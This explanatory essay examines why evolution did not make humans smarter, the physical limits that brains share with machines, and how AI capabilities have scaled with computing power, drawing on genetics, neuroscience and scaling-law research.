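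## Why did evolution not make people smarter still?

In the canoe model, a small improvement in how well each person learns makes a large difference to the whole group. Biologists can also improve learning in animals with fairly simple changes. In 1999, Ya-Ping Tang and colleagues gave mice extra copies of a gene for a receptor that neurons use to form memories, and the mice learned faster and remembered longer. If changing one gene can do that, it is odd that natural selection had not already made the same change.

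*The Wisdom of Nature* (Bostrom and Sandberg, 2008) turns this puzzle into a test for any proposed improvement to the human body or mind. The test, called the "evolutionary optimality challenge," is to explain why we have not already evolved that way if the change would be an improvement. If nobody has a good answer, the change may well do some hidden harm. The mice with the extra gene may be an example, because Feng Wei and colleagues reported in 2001 that these mice also reacted more strongly to pain from inflammation.

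### Three kinds of answer

One good answer is that conditions have changed. A brain that kept growing for slightly longer in infancy would have needed more food and delayed adulthood, and both were much more dangerous for hunter-gatherers than they are for people with plenty of food. *The Evolutionary Optimality Challenge* (Bostrom, Sandberg and van der Merwe, 2021) also points out that a hunter-gatherer who concentrated for hours could miss a predator, while an office worker has to concentrate that long. It suggests that people might now benefit from being better at mathematics even if it made them worse at smelling things or finding their way.

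Genes adapt slowly to such changes. Even a mutation with a 3% advantage would take about 22,000 years to spread through a population of 500,000, and writing is only about 5,000 years old.

Another answer is that people want things that do not increase the number of their descendants. Someone may value mathematical ability for the beauty of mathematics or for a better job, even if it never brought anyone more children. But Bostrom and Sandberg add that whoever gives this answer should be able to explain how the change would have reduced fitness, and that effect has to be one we can accept.

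The last kind of answer is that evolution could not produce a better design. Bodies build themselves from proteins in water, so no animal could have evolved silicon chips to help its brain calculate. Evolution can also get stuck when every small change makes things worse. For example, people might be better off without an appendix, but a smaller appendix is more likely to become infected, so selection may keep it from shrinking away. Brains could be similarly stuck if a better layout required many connections to change at once, though this is speculation.

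### Trade-offs inside the mind

The psychologists Thomas Hills and Ralph Hertwig argued in 2011 that some mental abilities also get in each other's way. One of their examples is the balance between focus and flexibility. Suppose it takes a woman five minutes to walk from one berry bush to the next. After t minutes at a bush, she has picked this share of its berries:

1 − exp(−0.6t).

The first minute brings far more berries than the tenth. Counting the walk, she gathers the most per minute, 0.104 of a bush, if she leaves after about 2.9 minutes. She gathers 0.075 per minute if she leaves after one minute and 0.067 if she stays for ten. A drug that made her more persistent would therefore help her if she usually left too early, but not if she already left at the right time.

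Some drug experiments fit this pattern. Delia Randall and colleagues found in 2005 that modafinil, which keeps people awake, improved performance only among participants with lower IQs. In 2009, Martha Farah and colleagues gave people amphetamines before a word puzzle, and those who were usually bad at it improved while those who were usually good at it got worse. But small experiments can produce this pattern by luck, because people who happen to do unusually badly or well in one session tend to score closer to their average in the next.

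The berry picker can't be at two bushes at once, so she can't avoid her trade-off. The trade-off limits how much persistence is useful to her, but more intelligence could still help. If the walk takes 20 minutes, she should leave a bush after 4.6 minutes instead of 2.9. If she can judge the distance and adjust how long she stays, she will do better across different forests than someone who always stays for the same time.

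Hills and Hertwig also describe a conflict between memory and generalisation. The neuropsychologist Alexander Luria studied Solomon Shereshevskii, whose memory seemed to have no limit. Shereshevskii had trouble recognising faces because he remembered every expression and each one looked different to him. It is risky to infer a general law from such an unusual case. A mind could in principle store every expression and still ignore the differences when recognising a friend. This would take more storage, which in a brain means more tissue and energy.

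In a simple model, two abilities conflict only because the total amount of brain tissue is fixed. Suppose they share 100 units of tissue, and performance at each is the square root of the units it gets. With 50 units each, both reach 7.07. If 10 units move from one to the other, one ability gains 0.67 and the other loses 0.75. Hills and Hertwig expect losses to exceed gains in this way whenever evolution has already found the best compromise between two traits. But with 200 units, both abilities could reach 10.

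People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others too, as the psychologist Charles Spearman reported in 1904. This suggests that living people do not differ mainly in how they divide a fixed total among mental abilities, because then people with good memories would tend to be bad at reasoning. They must differ partly in something that helps with many kinds of thinking.

### Brain volume and test scores

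Brain volume might be part of this. Bostrom and Sandberg cite a correlation of about 0.33 between brain size and cognitive ability, and Bostrom and colleagues give 0.4. Larger collections of studies suggest a weaker correlation, about 0.2 to 0.25. Jakob Pietschnig and colleagues combined 88 studies in 2015 and got 0.24. They also found signs that researchers had often left weak results unpublished, which would explain some of the higher estimates.

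IQ has a standard deviation of 15 points. If the correlation between brain volume and IQ is 0.2 to 0.25, people whose brains are one standard deviation larger than average score about 3 to 3.75 points higher on average. At those correlations, differences in brain volume account for only 4% to 6% of the variation in IQ.

The effect of volume itself may be smaller still, because a healthy childhood could enlarge the brain and separately raise test scores. Comparing siblings removes many of the differences between families. In 2019, James Lee and colleagues compared siblings using data on about a thousand people. After correcting for measurement error, they found a within-family correlation of 0.18 between brain volume and test scores, or 2.7 IQ points per standard deviation of brain volume. Even this may overstate the effect, because siblings inherit different genes, some of which could affect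 both brain size and wiring.

If each standard deviation of brain volume, about 10%, adds 3 to 3.75 IQ points, people would need brains 40% to 50% larger to gain 15 points from size alone. The brain uses about a fifth of the body's energy at rest, so their bodies would need 8% to 10% more resting energy. This extrapolates well beyond the normal range, but it suggests that adding tissue takes a lot of energy for the intelligence gained. Evolution could have stopped enlarging brains for that reason even if there were ways to improve them that used less energy.

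### Thousands of small effects

If there are ways to raise intelligence with fewer drawbacks, selection should have found some of them. One reason it may not have found them all is that intelligence depends on a very large number of genes. In 2022, Aysu Okbay and colleagues used data on three million people to link almost 4,000 gene variants to years of schooling, each with a tiny effect. Some of these variants may be good for one thing and bad for another, while others may be slightly harmful mutations that selection has not removed.

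Selection can't remove such mutations completely, because new ones keep appearing. Suppose that in each generation, mutation damages one in 100,000 copies of a gene, and that each damaged copy lowers its carrier's fitness by 0.1%. If q is the share of copies with damage, new mutations raise q by 0.00001 per generation, while selection lowers it by about 0.001q. The two balance when

q = 0.00001/0.001 = 0.01.

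So 1% of the copies are always damaged. A mutation that did a tenth as much harm would be ten times as common, because selection would remove it more slowly.

Now suppose that 5,000 genes like this affect the brain. Everyone has two copies of each, and 99% of the copies of every gene work properly, so the average person has 100 damaged copies out of 10,000, with a standard deviation of about 10. If every ten damaged copies lowered IQ by 5 points, a person with none would score 50 points above average. The chance that someone has none is 0.99 to the power 10,000, or about 2 in 10⁴⁴, so nobody like that would ever be born.

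Geneticists call the total harm from such mutations the mutation load. The numbers above are invented, and the effects of real mutations may not simply add up over such a large range. But the example shows how a population can remain far less intelligent than its own gene variants would allow.

Andrea Ganna and colleagues found in 2016 that people with very rare mutations that disrupt important genes had slightly less schooling, especially if those genes were very active in the brain. These mutations explained less of the variation in schooling than common genetic variants did, so harmful mutations are probably only part of the reason evolution did not make people smarter.

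### Was selection still at work recently?

If our ancestors had already reached their best level of intelligence, gene variants that improve thinking should have stopped spreading. Geneticists use polygenic scores to look for recent changes. They calculate a score by adding up the variants a person carries, giving more weight to those more strongly linked to a trait, such as schooling, in living people.

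Akbari, Perry and colleagues (2026), in *Ancient DNA reveals pervasive directional selection across West Eurasia*, compared DNA from 15,836 ancient people who lived in Europe and the Near East over the past 18,000 years with DNA from 6,438 living people. A variant can become more common simply because migrants bring it, so the researchers checked whether the date when a person lived helped predict their variants after accounting for how closely everyone was related.

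Over ten thousand years, the average score for performance on intelligence tests rose by 0.74 standard deviations, the score for schooling by 0.63, and the score for household income by 1.12. Most of the increase happened before about 2,000 years ago.

Intelligence may have changed much less than these scores did. If a score explains a tenth of the variation in test results, its correlation with them is about 0.32. The rise would then predict a gain of 0.74 × 0.32 × 15, or about 3.5 IQ points. This assumes that the variants had the same effects in ancient farmers as in people today, which nobody can check. The full genetic change could have been larger, because the score leaves out many variants.

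The trend itself seems fairly solid. It disappeared only after Akbari and colleagues left out between 449 and 1,056 regions of the genome, depending on the trait. For schooling, they also found it when they weighted the variants by their effects in East Asians, whose population history is different. It also appeared, though less clearly, when they used effects measured within families.

It is much harder to tell which trait selection favoured. Hardly anyone went to school for most of that period. Many of the variants linked to schooling and test scores also seem to protect against traits related to type 2 diabetes, so selection may have acted partly on how bodies use food. Related traits do not all show the same trend. *Multivariate genome-wide association analysis of dyslexia and quantitative reading skill* reports no sign of selection on variants linked to dyslexia over the past 15,000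 years, though it tested only 104 of them.

Akbari and colleagues found no trend in variants linked to brain volume, but there could still be a small one. The genetic correlation between brain volume and schooling is about 0.26, so a rise of 0.63 in the schooling score would be expected to raise the brain volume score by only about 0.16. The margin of error for the other traits was about 0.12, so an increase that small would be easy to miss.

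### The modern reversal

In some modern countries, the trend has reversed. Kong, Frigge and colleagues (2017), in *Selection against variants in the genome associated with educational attainment*, studied 109,120 Icelanders and found that those with higher genetic scores for schooling had fewer children, mainly because they started families later. The difference was larger among women, and it remained when the researchers compared people with the same amount of schooling.

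The average score fell by about 0.010 standard deviations per decade among Icelanders born between 1910 and 1990. This decline is about 16 times as fast as the average rise in the ancient data and would cancel that rise in about 630 years. Kong and colleagues say the full genetic component could be falling two to three times as fast as the score, which covers only part of it.

*Human Capital Mediates Natural Selection in Contemporary Humans* offers an economic explanation. People who can earn more can afford more children, but they also give up more income when they take time to raise them. The balance can differ between the sexes. *Natural selection on reproductive timing varies by education in twentieth-century Estonia* reports that selection on schooling worked in opposite directions in men and women, and researchers have found similar differences in the Nordic countries.

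The Icelandic trend shows how fitness can differ from what people value. Education did not become less useful to Icelanders when they started having children later. Selection can make variants linked to schooling less common even while the people who carry them live well and think clearly.

### What polygenic scores cannot measure

A polygenic score adds up statistical links found mostly in people of European descent in industrial societies. Some of those links reflect the home that parents provide or how schools treat children, rather than how a child's brain works, so the score does not measure anyone's intelligence.

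The scores also provide no basis for comparing the intelligence of different populations. Many of the variants in a score have no effect themselves but tend to be inherited along with others that do. This association varies between populations, and so do living conditions.

Research on height shows how badly such comparisons can go wrong. Akbari and colleagues found an apparently overwhelming trend in the genetic score for height when they ignored differences in ancestry, but it disappeared once they corrected for them. *The selection landscape and genetic legacy of ancient Eurasians* similarly links height differences between northern and southern Europeans to steppe ancestry rather than to selection. Mistakes about intelligence would be harder to notice because intelligence is harder to measure than height.

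### Limits on intelligence and limits on our ancestors

Scarce food and difficult births limited the brains of people who faced them, but a richer environment can relax those limits without changing how brains work. Slow adaptation, harmful mutations and designs that evolution can't reach limited what selection could achieve, so better brains were possible. When fitness differs from what people value, selection may stop favouring intelligence at any level, so the level at which it stopped doesn't show how intelligent a mind can become.

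Trade-offs inside the mind come closest to a general limit. Any thinker with limited time and storage has to give up some things to concentrate on others. More storage eases the conflict, but possibly with diminishing returns. In the model with two abilities, doubling the tissue improves each ability by only 41%. That figure follows from the assumption that ability grows with the square root of tissue, and nobody has measured the real curve. Delays and noise in nerve signals may set further limits, which depend on physics and materials.

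Evidence from living people counts against a ceiling on intelligence near the human average. Many people score far above the average without obvious harm to their health. In 2011, Catherine Calvin and colleagues combined studies of early intelligence test scores and later deaths, and found that a score one standard deviation higher was associated with a 24% lower risk of dying during the period studied. Wealth and education may explain some of this, but a large hidden disadvantage of high intelligence should have pushed the risk up. The data cover only the range of human scores, so they can't show whether a mind well beyond the most intelligent humans would face new disadvantages.

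## Which physical limits on brains also apply to machines?

In 2011, the journalist Douglas Fox described four physical limits on neurons in Scientific American. Signals take longer to cross a larger brain. Axons, the fibres that carry a neuron's signals, have to be thick to carry them quickly. Connections use a lot of space and energy, and very thin axons fire at random. Machines have similar problems, but often at such a different scale that a limit on brains hardly affects a data centre.

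### Crossing a brain and crossing a data centre

In *Developmental trajectory of transmission speed in the human brain*, van Blooijs, van den Boom and colleagues (2023) measured how fast signals travel in living people, using electrodes that surgeons had placed on the brains of 74 epilepsy patients. They gave a short electrical pulse in one area and timed the response in another. On long-range connections, signals travelled at about 3–6 metres per second in adults, roughly twice as fast as in children. The timing probably includes the receiving neurons' response, so signals may travel somewhat faster along the axons themselves.

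The average modern human brain has a volume of 1,330 cm³ and would be 13.6 cm across if it were a sphere. *Brain of the African elephant (Loxodonta africana)* (2005) gives a volume of 3,887 cm³ for an elephant brain, which would be 19.5 cm across as a sphere. The table assumes signals travel at the same speed in both brains. For the data centre, it assumes one kilometre of optical fibre, in which light travels at about 200,000 km per second.

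| | Distance | Time to cross (milliseconds) |
|---|---|---|
| Human brain | 13.6 cm | 23–45 |
| Elephant brain | 19.5 cm | 33–65 |
| Data centre | 1 km | 0.005 |

The elephant's delay is only 43% longer than ours, so delay alone doesn't explain well why elephants are not smarter than people. The data centre is thousands of times quicker to cross than either brain, although network switches add to its delay. In 23 milliseconds, light in a fibre travels 4,600 km, about the width of the United States.

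But chips also work much faster than neurons. A neuron's electrical pulse lasts about a millisecond, and a signal takes 23 to 45 times that long to cross the human brain. A chip that runs at a billion steps per second completes 5,000 steps while a signal crosses the data centre. Relative to the speed of the parts, crossing the data centre takes over a hundred times as long as crossing the brain. The chips would be idle most of the time if they had to wait for data from a distant chip at every step.

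### Why brains don't just use faster axons

According to Fox, doubling an axon's width doubles its energy use but makes its signals only about 40% faster, which implies that speed rises with the square root of width. But van Blooijs and colleagues note that in axons with myelin, a fatty insulating layer, speed rises roughly in proportion to width. Many long-range connections have myelin, so speeding up their signals takes less energy than Fox suggests.

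It is still expensive. Suppose a brain becomes twice as wide, which gives it eight times the volume. To keep its delays the same, signals have to travel twice as fast. Even if speed is proportional to width, every long axon must be twice as long and twice as thick, so it takes up

2 × 2² = 8

times the volume. The larger brain has room for no more long axons than the smaller one had. Under the square-root rule, each axon has to be four times as thick and takes up 2 × 4² = 32 times the volume, so the larger brain has room for only a quarter as many.

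In real brains, signals take somewhat longer to cross as brain size increases. Phillips, Stimpson and colleagues (2015), in *The corpus callosum in primates*, examined the bundle of axons that joins the two halves of the brain in 14 primate species, including humans. The largest brain had 97 times the mass of the smallest, which would make it about 4.6 times as wide. Across species, the estimated crossing time ranged from 3 to 9 milliseconds for the fastest axons and from 11 to 38 milliseconds for typical ones. Thicker axons made up for only part of the extra distance. According to *Evolution amplified processing with temporally dispersed slow neuronal connectivity in primates*, these axons are no thicker in humans than in chimpanzees, although the human brain has about three times the volume, which would make it about 44% wider.

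These delays may have changed how brains are organised. *Time is of the essence* (1994) suggests that the two halves of the human brain specialise because typical signals between some areas take over 25 milliseconds each way, which is too slow for work that needs many quick exchanges. *Distribution of axon diameters in cortical white matter* raises the possibility that the long delays of slow axons are also useful.

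### The price of staying connected

If every neuron connected directly to every other, the number of connections would grow with the square of the number of neurons. A hundred neurons would need 4,950 connections. Splitting them into ten groups of ten, with full connections inside each group and one connection between each pair of groups, takes only 495, but a message may then have to pass through two other neurons.

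Large brains do something similar. The neuroscientist Mark Changizi told Fox that as brains grow, they divide into more specialised areas because they can't keep everything well connected, and that this division doesn't make them smarter. If the bundle of nerve fibres between the two halves grew fast enough to keep them as well connected as in a smaller brain, without longer delays, it would push the halves further apart and cancel the benefit.

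Later work complicates Fox's claim that wiring takes up a growing share of larger brains. According to the formulas in *Different scaling of white matter volume, cortical connectivity, and gyrification*, a rodent with ten times as many neurons in its cortex has about a hundred times as much white matter (the tissue that contains the long axons), and its axons are about 40% thicker. In primates, axon thickness hardly changes as the number of neurons grows. *Scaling principles of white matter connectivity* also cites comparative studies suggesting that white matter does not keep pace with the cortex in large-brained primates. These primates save space on wiring, presumably by having fewer direct connections for their size.

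Using those connections takes most of the cortex's energy. The usual estimate is 80%, four times as much as everything else uses. Levy and Calvert (2021), in *Communication consumes 35 times more energy than computation in the human cortex*, put the ratio much higher. Their preprint, *Cerebral cortical communication overshadows computational energy-use*, gives 3.5 watts for long-distance communication and 0.1 watts for computation. The ratio depends on which of a neuron's activities count as computation, but communication uses much more energy on both estimates.

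### How thin can an axon be?

Smaller neurons would shorten distances and save energy, but noise limits how small they can be. An axon carries a pulse by opening ion channels, tiny protein valves that let charged atoms through its membrane. Heat sometimes opens a channel by accident. This doesn't matter in a thick axon with many channels, but in a very thin one a single channel can set off a false pulse. Adding channels helps, but a neuron needs four times as many to double the strength of its signal relative to the noise, according to *Homeostatic regulation of neuronal function*.

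The neuroscientist Simon Laughlin told Fox that axons become "impossibly noisy" at 150 to 200 nanometres (billionths of a metre) across, but his own simulations suggest a less abrupt limit. In *Stochastic Simulations on the Reliability of Action Potential Propagation in Thin Axons*, Faisal and Laughlin (2007) found that a simulated axon 200 nanometres wide fired by accident about once a second, and that communication broke down only below 80 to 100 nanometres. Fewer than 1% of real pulses failed to arrive, but the timing of pulses became less precise, and after two millimetres each pulse carried 2.6 bits of information instead of 3.5.

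Many important axons in the brain are 100 to 300 nanometres wide, so there is little room to shrink them. Almost all of the evidence for this limit comes from simulations, because it is hard to record from inside such thin fibres.

Transistors, the switches in computer chips, also become unreliable when they are too small. Fox warned that below about 10 nanometres, a difference of one boron atom could make a transistor behave unpredictably. Engineers can change the transistor's materials or shape, or correct errors afterwards. If a stored bit has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being wrong, storing three copies and taking a majority vote reduces the chance of error to about 3 in a million. This uses more hardware, but it lets a machine produce reliable results from somewhat unreliable parts.

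### Do extra neurons bring less and less?

Fox's article also describes some advantages of size. With more paths between neurons, each pulse can carry more information, so neurons in large brains can fire less often. But the burdens of size also grow, so Balasubramanian expects extra neurons to bring diminishing returns. Laughlin also expects each further investment to become less worthwhile, though he doubts that brains face a hard limit comparable to the speed of light.

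These are informed judgements, since nobody has measured how intelligence rises with the number of neurons while everything else stays the same. The brain mass needed for more neurons also depends on the brain's design. A rodent brain with twice the mass of another has only about 60% more neurons, because its neurons are also bigger. At that rate, ten times as many neurons require about 30 times the brain mass. Most primate neurons stay small, so ten times as many require only about ten times the mass. *The Physical Limits to Genius*, Fox's updated article in Scientific American, reports that a rodent with as many neurons as a human would need a brain weighing 45 kg.

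Primates thus escaped much of a limit that rodents face, even though both use neurons. The biologist Gerhard Roth points out that bees, octopuses, crows and mammals have strikingly similar circuits for tasks such as vision and navigation. Fox takes this similarity as a sign that little room for improvement remains, which may be true of neurons, but engineers can use other components.

### Ten limits

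Here "another scale" means that a machine faces the same kind of limit at a very different size or speed.

| Limit | In brains | In machines | Does it bind machines? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Energy | About 20 watts, from food | Hundreds of megawatts, from power plants | At another scale |
| Heat | Brain tissue must stay near 37 °C | Cooling systems must carry heat away from chips | At another scale |
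| Delay | Tens of milliseconds to cross | Microseconds to cross, but thousands of chip steps | At another scale |
| Noise | Ion channels open at random | Bits flip, but machines can correct them | At another scale |
| Wiring | Axons take up space and energy | Moving data takes far more energy than arithmetic | Yes |
| Size at birth | The head must fit through the birth canal | No equivalent | No |
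| Growth time | About twelve years to full size | Months or years to build and train, but not for every copy | At another scale |
| Lifespan | Skills die with their owner | Software can move to new hardware | No |
| Copying | Years of teaching, with losses | Exact copies, given hardware to run them on | No |
| Redesign | Small changes, each useful at once | Engineers can replace the whole design | No |

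Copying does the most to change the economics of learning. A million people who each need 20 years to become productive spend a total of 20 million years growing up. Developers train a model once and can then run as many copies as their hardware allows. Expensive training matters much less if a million copies can share the result, so the limit becomes chips and electricity instead of learning time.

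Machines also have to get rid of heat, which is easy to overlook because their cooling systems can be so large. Nearly all the electricity a data centre uses turns into heat. A data centre using 946 megawatts would need about 23 tonnes of cooling water per second if the water warmed by 10 °C. Cooling on that scale is routine for power stations but could not fit inside a skull.

### Twenty watts and 946 megawatts

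The human brain runs on about 20 watts (Wang, 2026, *How does the brain do more with less energy?*). The research group Epoch AI's September 2026 ranking lists Colossus 2 as the largest AI data centre in operation, with a capacity of about 946 megawatts. That is roughly 47 million times the brain's power use.

This does not make the data centre 47 million times as intelligent as a person, or equal to 47 million people, because machines and brains turn power into useful thinking at different rates. According to a report on brain computation published by the funder Coefficient Giving, 10¹⁵ operations per second are more likely than not enough to match the human brain, given the right software. *The energy challenges of artificial superintelligence* reports that the supercomputer Frontier performs about 1.7 × 10¹⁸ operations per second on 21 megawatts. At that efficiency, matching one brain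 would take about 12,500 watts, so 946 megawatts would be enough for about 76,000 brains.

Even 76,000 is only a rough conversion. Specialised AI chips do more operations per watt than Frontier, and the figure for the brain could be wrong by several factors of ten. According to the report, the right software may be very hard to create, and without it the extra operations might achieve little. A data centre divides its power among many jobs, so a single AI system may get only a small share.

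The ratio does show how much more energy developers can use than evolution could. Doubling a hominin's brain from 10 to 20 watts would have taken another 200 kcal of food every day, even in years when food was scarce. Ten watts of electricity for a year is 88 kilowatt-hours, which an American household can buy for less than $20. The energy demand that helped stop brain growth in our ancestors is therefore almost irrelevant to a machine that uses the same power.

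The gain in intelligence from the extra power depends on the cognitive return. If intelligence grew with the square root of power, 47 million times as much power would give roughly 6,900 times as much intelligence. If each doubling of power added a fixed amount of intelligence, the same increase would add only about 25 times that amount. Researchers have to measure the actual curve for AI systems, for example by fitting scaling laws.

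### What still holds machines back

*The energy challenges of artificial superintelligence* argues that a machine far more intelligent than people is highly unlikely in the foreseeable future, because it would need more energy than civilisation can supply. By the conversion above, a machine with a thousand times a brain's computing power would need about 12.5 megawatts, well within the capacity of existing data centres. The argument therefore holds only if superintelligence takes vastly more computation than that, or if the conversion is badly wrong. The second is a serious possibility, because the same paper warns that measuring brains in computer operations may be a mistake.

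Energy supply is still a practical limit. At full power, the data centre would draw 946 megawatts, enough for roughly 800,000 American homes. Another 47-million-fold increase would take far more power than humanity produces, so developers can't repeat the jump from the brain to the data centre just by building bigger.

More energy-efficient hardware could help. According to Landauer's principle, erasing one bit takes at least about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules at body temperature. *Highly energy-efficient information-handling dynamics of the brain* estimates that modern computers use about a billion times their theoretical minimum, so in principle they could become vastly more efficient.

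It also puts the brain's minimum at 2.37 watts and its actual use for computing and communication at about 3 watts, which would leave almost no room for improvement. That is hard to believe, because at the minimum energy per bit, 2.37 watts could erase over nine billion bits per second for every neuron, while a pulse in Faisal and Laughlin's simulation carried only about 3.5 bits. Levy and Calvert, by contrast, calculate that a neuron's computation uses about 10⁸ times the ideal minimum. The two estimates use very different definitions of information, so neither shows how much better a practical machine could be.

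Communication takes a lot of energy in machines too. *Dendritic nonlinearities mitigate communication costs* reports that fetching two numbers from memory can take about 64,000 times as much energy as adding them. Engineers reduce this ratio by using each fetched number many times. If a chip uses the same numbers in a thousand additions, the fetching takes only about 64 times as much energy as the arithmetic. Still, a machine that has to keep moving data will spend most of its energy doing so, much as the brain does.

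Coordination can also cause diminishing returns without any shortage of energy. Suppose that 1% of a task consists of steps that have to happen one after another, and that any number of chips can share the rest. By a rule that the computer architect Gene Amdahl proposed in 1967, n chips finish the task

1/(0.01 + 0.99/n)

times as fast as one chip. A thousand chips are 91 times as fast, but a hundred thousand are only 99.9 times as fast. Adding users or independent problems gives the extra chips something to do. It does not speed up a single chain of reasoning in which every step depends on the one before.

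## What returns has the effort to build smarter AI brought so far?

AI developers can train the same kind of system many times with different amounts of computing power, keeping its design fixed, and see how much better the larger versions do. Nobody can run this experiment on brains. A scaling law is a formula that researchers fit to the results of such experiments.

Most scaling laws describe language models, which learn to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a text. Training adjusts a model's parameters, the numbers that determine its predictions. Researchers judge those predictions by the loss, which is high when the model assigns a low probability to the token that actually comes next.

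### How error falls with computing power

*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives the basic formula as

L = L∞ + AC^−α.

L is the loss, C is the computing power that training uses, and A is a constant. L∞ is the loss that remains however large C becomes, since nobody can predict every word of a text. The rest, AC^−α, is the reducible error, and α determines how quickly it falls as C grows.

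Jared Kaplan and colleagues put the exponent at about 0.054 in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), using a version without a floor. According to *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026), published estimates are typically around 0.05. At that value, ten times as much computing power cuts the reducible error by about 11% (10^−0.05 ≈ 0.89). Halving it takes about a million times as much computing power (2^20).

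These returns diminish steeply. Increasing computing power from 1 unit to 10 removes 10.9% of the original error. Increasing it from 10 to 100 removes another 9.7% but takes 90 extra units instead of 9, so each extra unit removes less than a tenth as much error.

The exponent may also fall as training runs grow. *Logarithmic-time Schedules* fits two exponents to its own data, about 0.115 for small runs and 0.032 for large ones. Halving the reducible error would take about 400 times as much computing power with the first exponent and about 2.5 billion times as much with the second. But these estimates depend a lot on the fitting method. Fitting a single exponent to the same data gives 0.044 without an error floor and 0.065 with one.

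A scaling law also assumes one way of training, and developers can find better ones. Training takes computing power roughly proportional to the number of parameters multiplied by the number of tokens of text. By Kaplan and colleagues' formulas, a developer with ten times the computing power should make the model about five times larger and use only about twice as much text. Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues trained over 400 models to test this and concluded in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022) that parameters and text should grow equally, by about 3.2 times each.

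Hoffmann and colleagues then trained Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on four times as much text as Gopher, an earlier model with 280 billion. Both used the same amount of computing power, but Chinchilla did better on a wide range of tests. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that Kaplan and colleagues had relied on the early stages of training runs, which made large models trained on little text look better than they were. The details of the newer formula are also uncertain. *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024) disputes the margins of error that Hoffmann and colleagues gave.

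Chinchilla's developers got better performance from the same resources by changing the method, much as hominin brains could improve through better algorithms without growing. Such changes shift the whole curve relating resources to performance. A scaling law for a fixed method therefore understates what developers gain when their methods also improve.

### Small errors and long tasks

A small fall in error can matter a lot if a task has many steps. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, start by assuming that a model gets each step right with the same probability p, whatever happened before, and that a single mistake ruins the task. The number of steps that the model finishes half the time is then

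H = ln(0.5)/ln(p).

H is 69 steps at 99% accuracy per step, 693 at 99.9%, and 6,931 at 99.99%. The first gain in accuracy is 0.9 percentage points and the second is only 0.09, but each multiplies the task length by about ten.

This doesn't turn the scaling law's diminishing returns into increasing ones. When mistakes are rare, H is about 0.69 divided by the chance of a mistake. If that chance fell in proportion to the reducible error, ten times as much computing power would lengthen the tasks by only 12%, and doubling their length would take a million times as much. The return on computing power depends on how quickly more of it makes mistakes rarer, which researchers have to measure separately from the loss.

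Sinha and colleagues tested models on a task that needs almost no knowledge or planning. They gave each model a list that paired common five-letter words with whole numbers, then named one word per turn and asked for the running total. All but the smallest models were nearly perfect on the first turn, but even the best, with 32 billion parameters, fell below 50% accuracy within 15 turns. Larger models stayed accurate for many more turns than smaller ones, and the gains did not seem to shrink with size, though the researchers compared at most four sizes of any model.

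The experiment also showed that the formula's assumptions are wrong. The models made more mistakes per step as the task went on, partly because mistakes already in the record made new ones more likely. The researchers confirmed this by inserting wrong answers into the record. Making the models larger did not solve the problem, but once again a change of method did. Models that reason in writing before they answer did not have the problem. One version of GPT-5 completed over 2,100 steps in a single turn, while Claude 4 Sonnet, the next best, completed 432.

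### Two measures of progress

The Epoch Capabilities Index combines scores from many tests of AI models into a single number. Epoch AI, which compiles the index, estimates that the best score has risen by about 14 to 15 points a year since 2024. For scale, Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025 (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026, *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*).

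METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures time horizons instead. It estimates how long skilled people need for various software and research tasks, has models attempt the same tasks, and works out the length of task that each model completes half the time. In *Time Horizon 1.1*, METR (2026) reports horizons of about four minutes for early versions of GPT-4 and 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5. The growth rate depends on where the trend starts:

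| Trend since | Doubling time | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days | 3.6-fold |
| 2023 | 131 days | 6.9-fold |
| 2024 | 89 days | 17-fold |

The measured horizon also depends on the choice of tasks. When METR revised its tasks, GPT-5's horizon rose by 55% and one GPT-4 version's fell by 57%. METR had timed people on only five of the 31 tasks expected to take a person at least eight hours. The margin of error for Claude Opus 4.5's horizon runs from 170 to 729 minutes.

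The same proportional increase in time horizon does not always reflect the same gain in ability. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalyses METR's 228 tasks and finds that, for AI models, tasks that take people 30 minutes are hardly more difficult than tasks that take 2 minutes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier for a model than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

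METR added longer and more open-ended tasks in November 2026. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) describes the capabilities that matter for AI research as improving quickly and becoming harder to measure. The exponential trend continued on tasks where a computer can check the answer, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models did worse on tasks that require judgement. For example, when METR asked them to design new evaluations of AI, its staff considered none of the designs useful.

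### What went into the progress

Developers have also used far more resources every year. Cunningham and colleagues collect these estimates, some of which end in 2024 or 2025:

| Input | Growth per year |
|---|---|
| Computing power for training leading models | 4- to 5-fold |
| Total AI computing capacity | 3.3-fold |
| Staff at leading AI companies | 2- to 3-fold |
| Algorithmic efficiency | about 3-fold |

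Algorithmic efficiency measures how much less computing power developers need to reach the same level of capability. If it triples each year, a result that takes 900 units of computing power this year will take 300 next year and 100 the year after.

If the computing power used for training grows 4.5-fold every year while the index rises by 14.5 points a year, each year's gain takes 4.5 times as much computing power as the previous year's. Returns on resources are therefore diminishing steeply, even though progress looks fast. Better algorithms also contributed to the gains, so the return on computing power alone was even lower.

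Cunningham and colleagues multiply computing power by algorithmic efficiency to get effective computing power, which has grown 12- to 15-fold a year. They estimate that each tenfold increase adds about 15 points to the index. If training budgets stopped growing and algorithms kept improving at the same rate, the index would rise by only about 7 points a year. Progress might slow even more, because some algorithmic improvements help only in very large training runs.

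However, the index's units are arbitrary. For convenience, Cunningham and colleagues convert a score of I into e^I. On that scale, capability multiplies by more than a million every year, and 1% more effective computing power brings 6.5% more capability, so the same data seem to show strongly *increasing* returns. Time horizons are also ambiguous, because since 2023 they have grown faster than computing power but more slowly than effective computing power.

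One way to avoid the problem is to ask how much a better model speeds up work on the next one, because the answer doesn't depend on whether the score is written as I or e^I.

### When would progress sustain itself?

In Good's intelligence explosion, machines use their intelligence to design better machines. Cunningham and colleagues ask when this would cause a self-sustaining acceleration, in which progress keeps speeding up even if the numbers of human researchers and chips stay the same. For this to happen, each doubling of research input must lead to more than one doubling of research capability.

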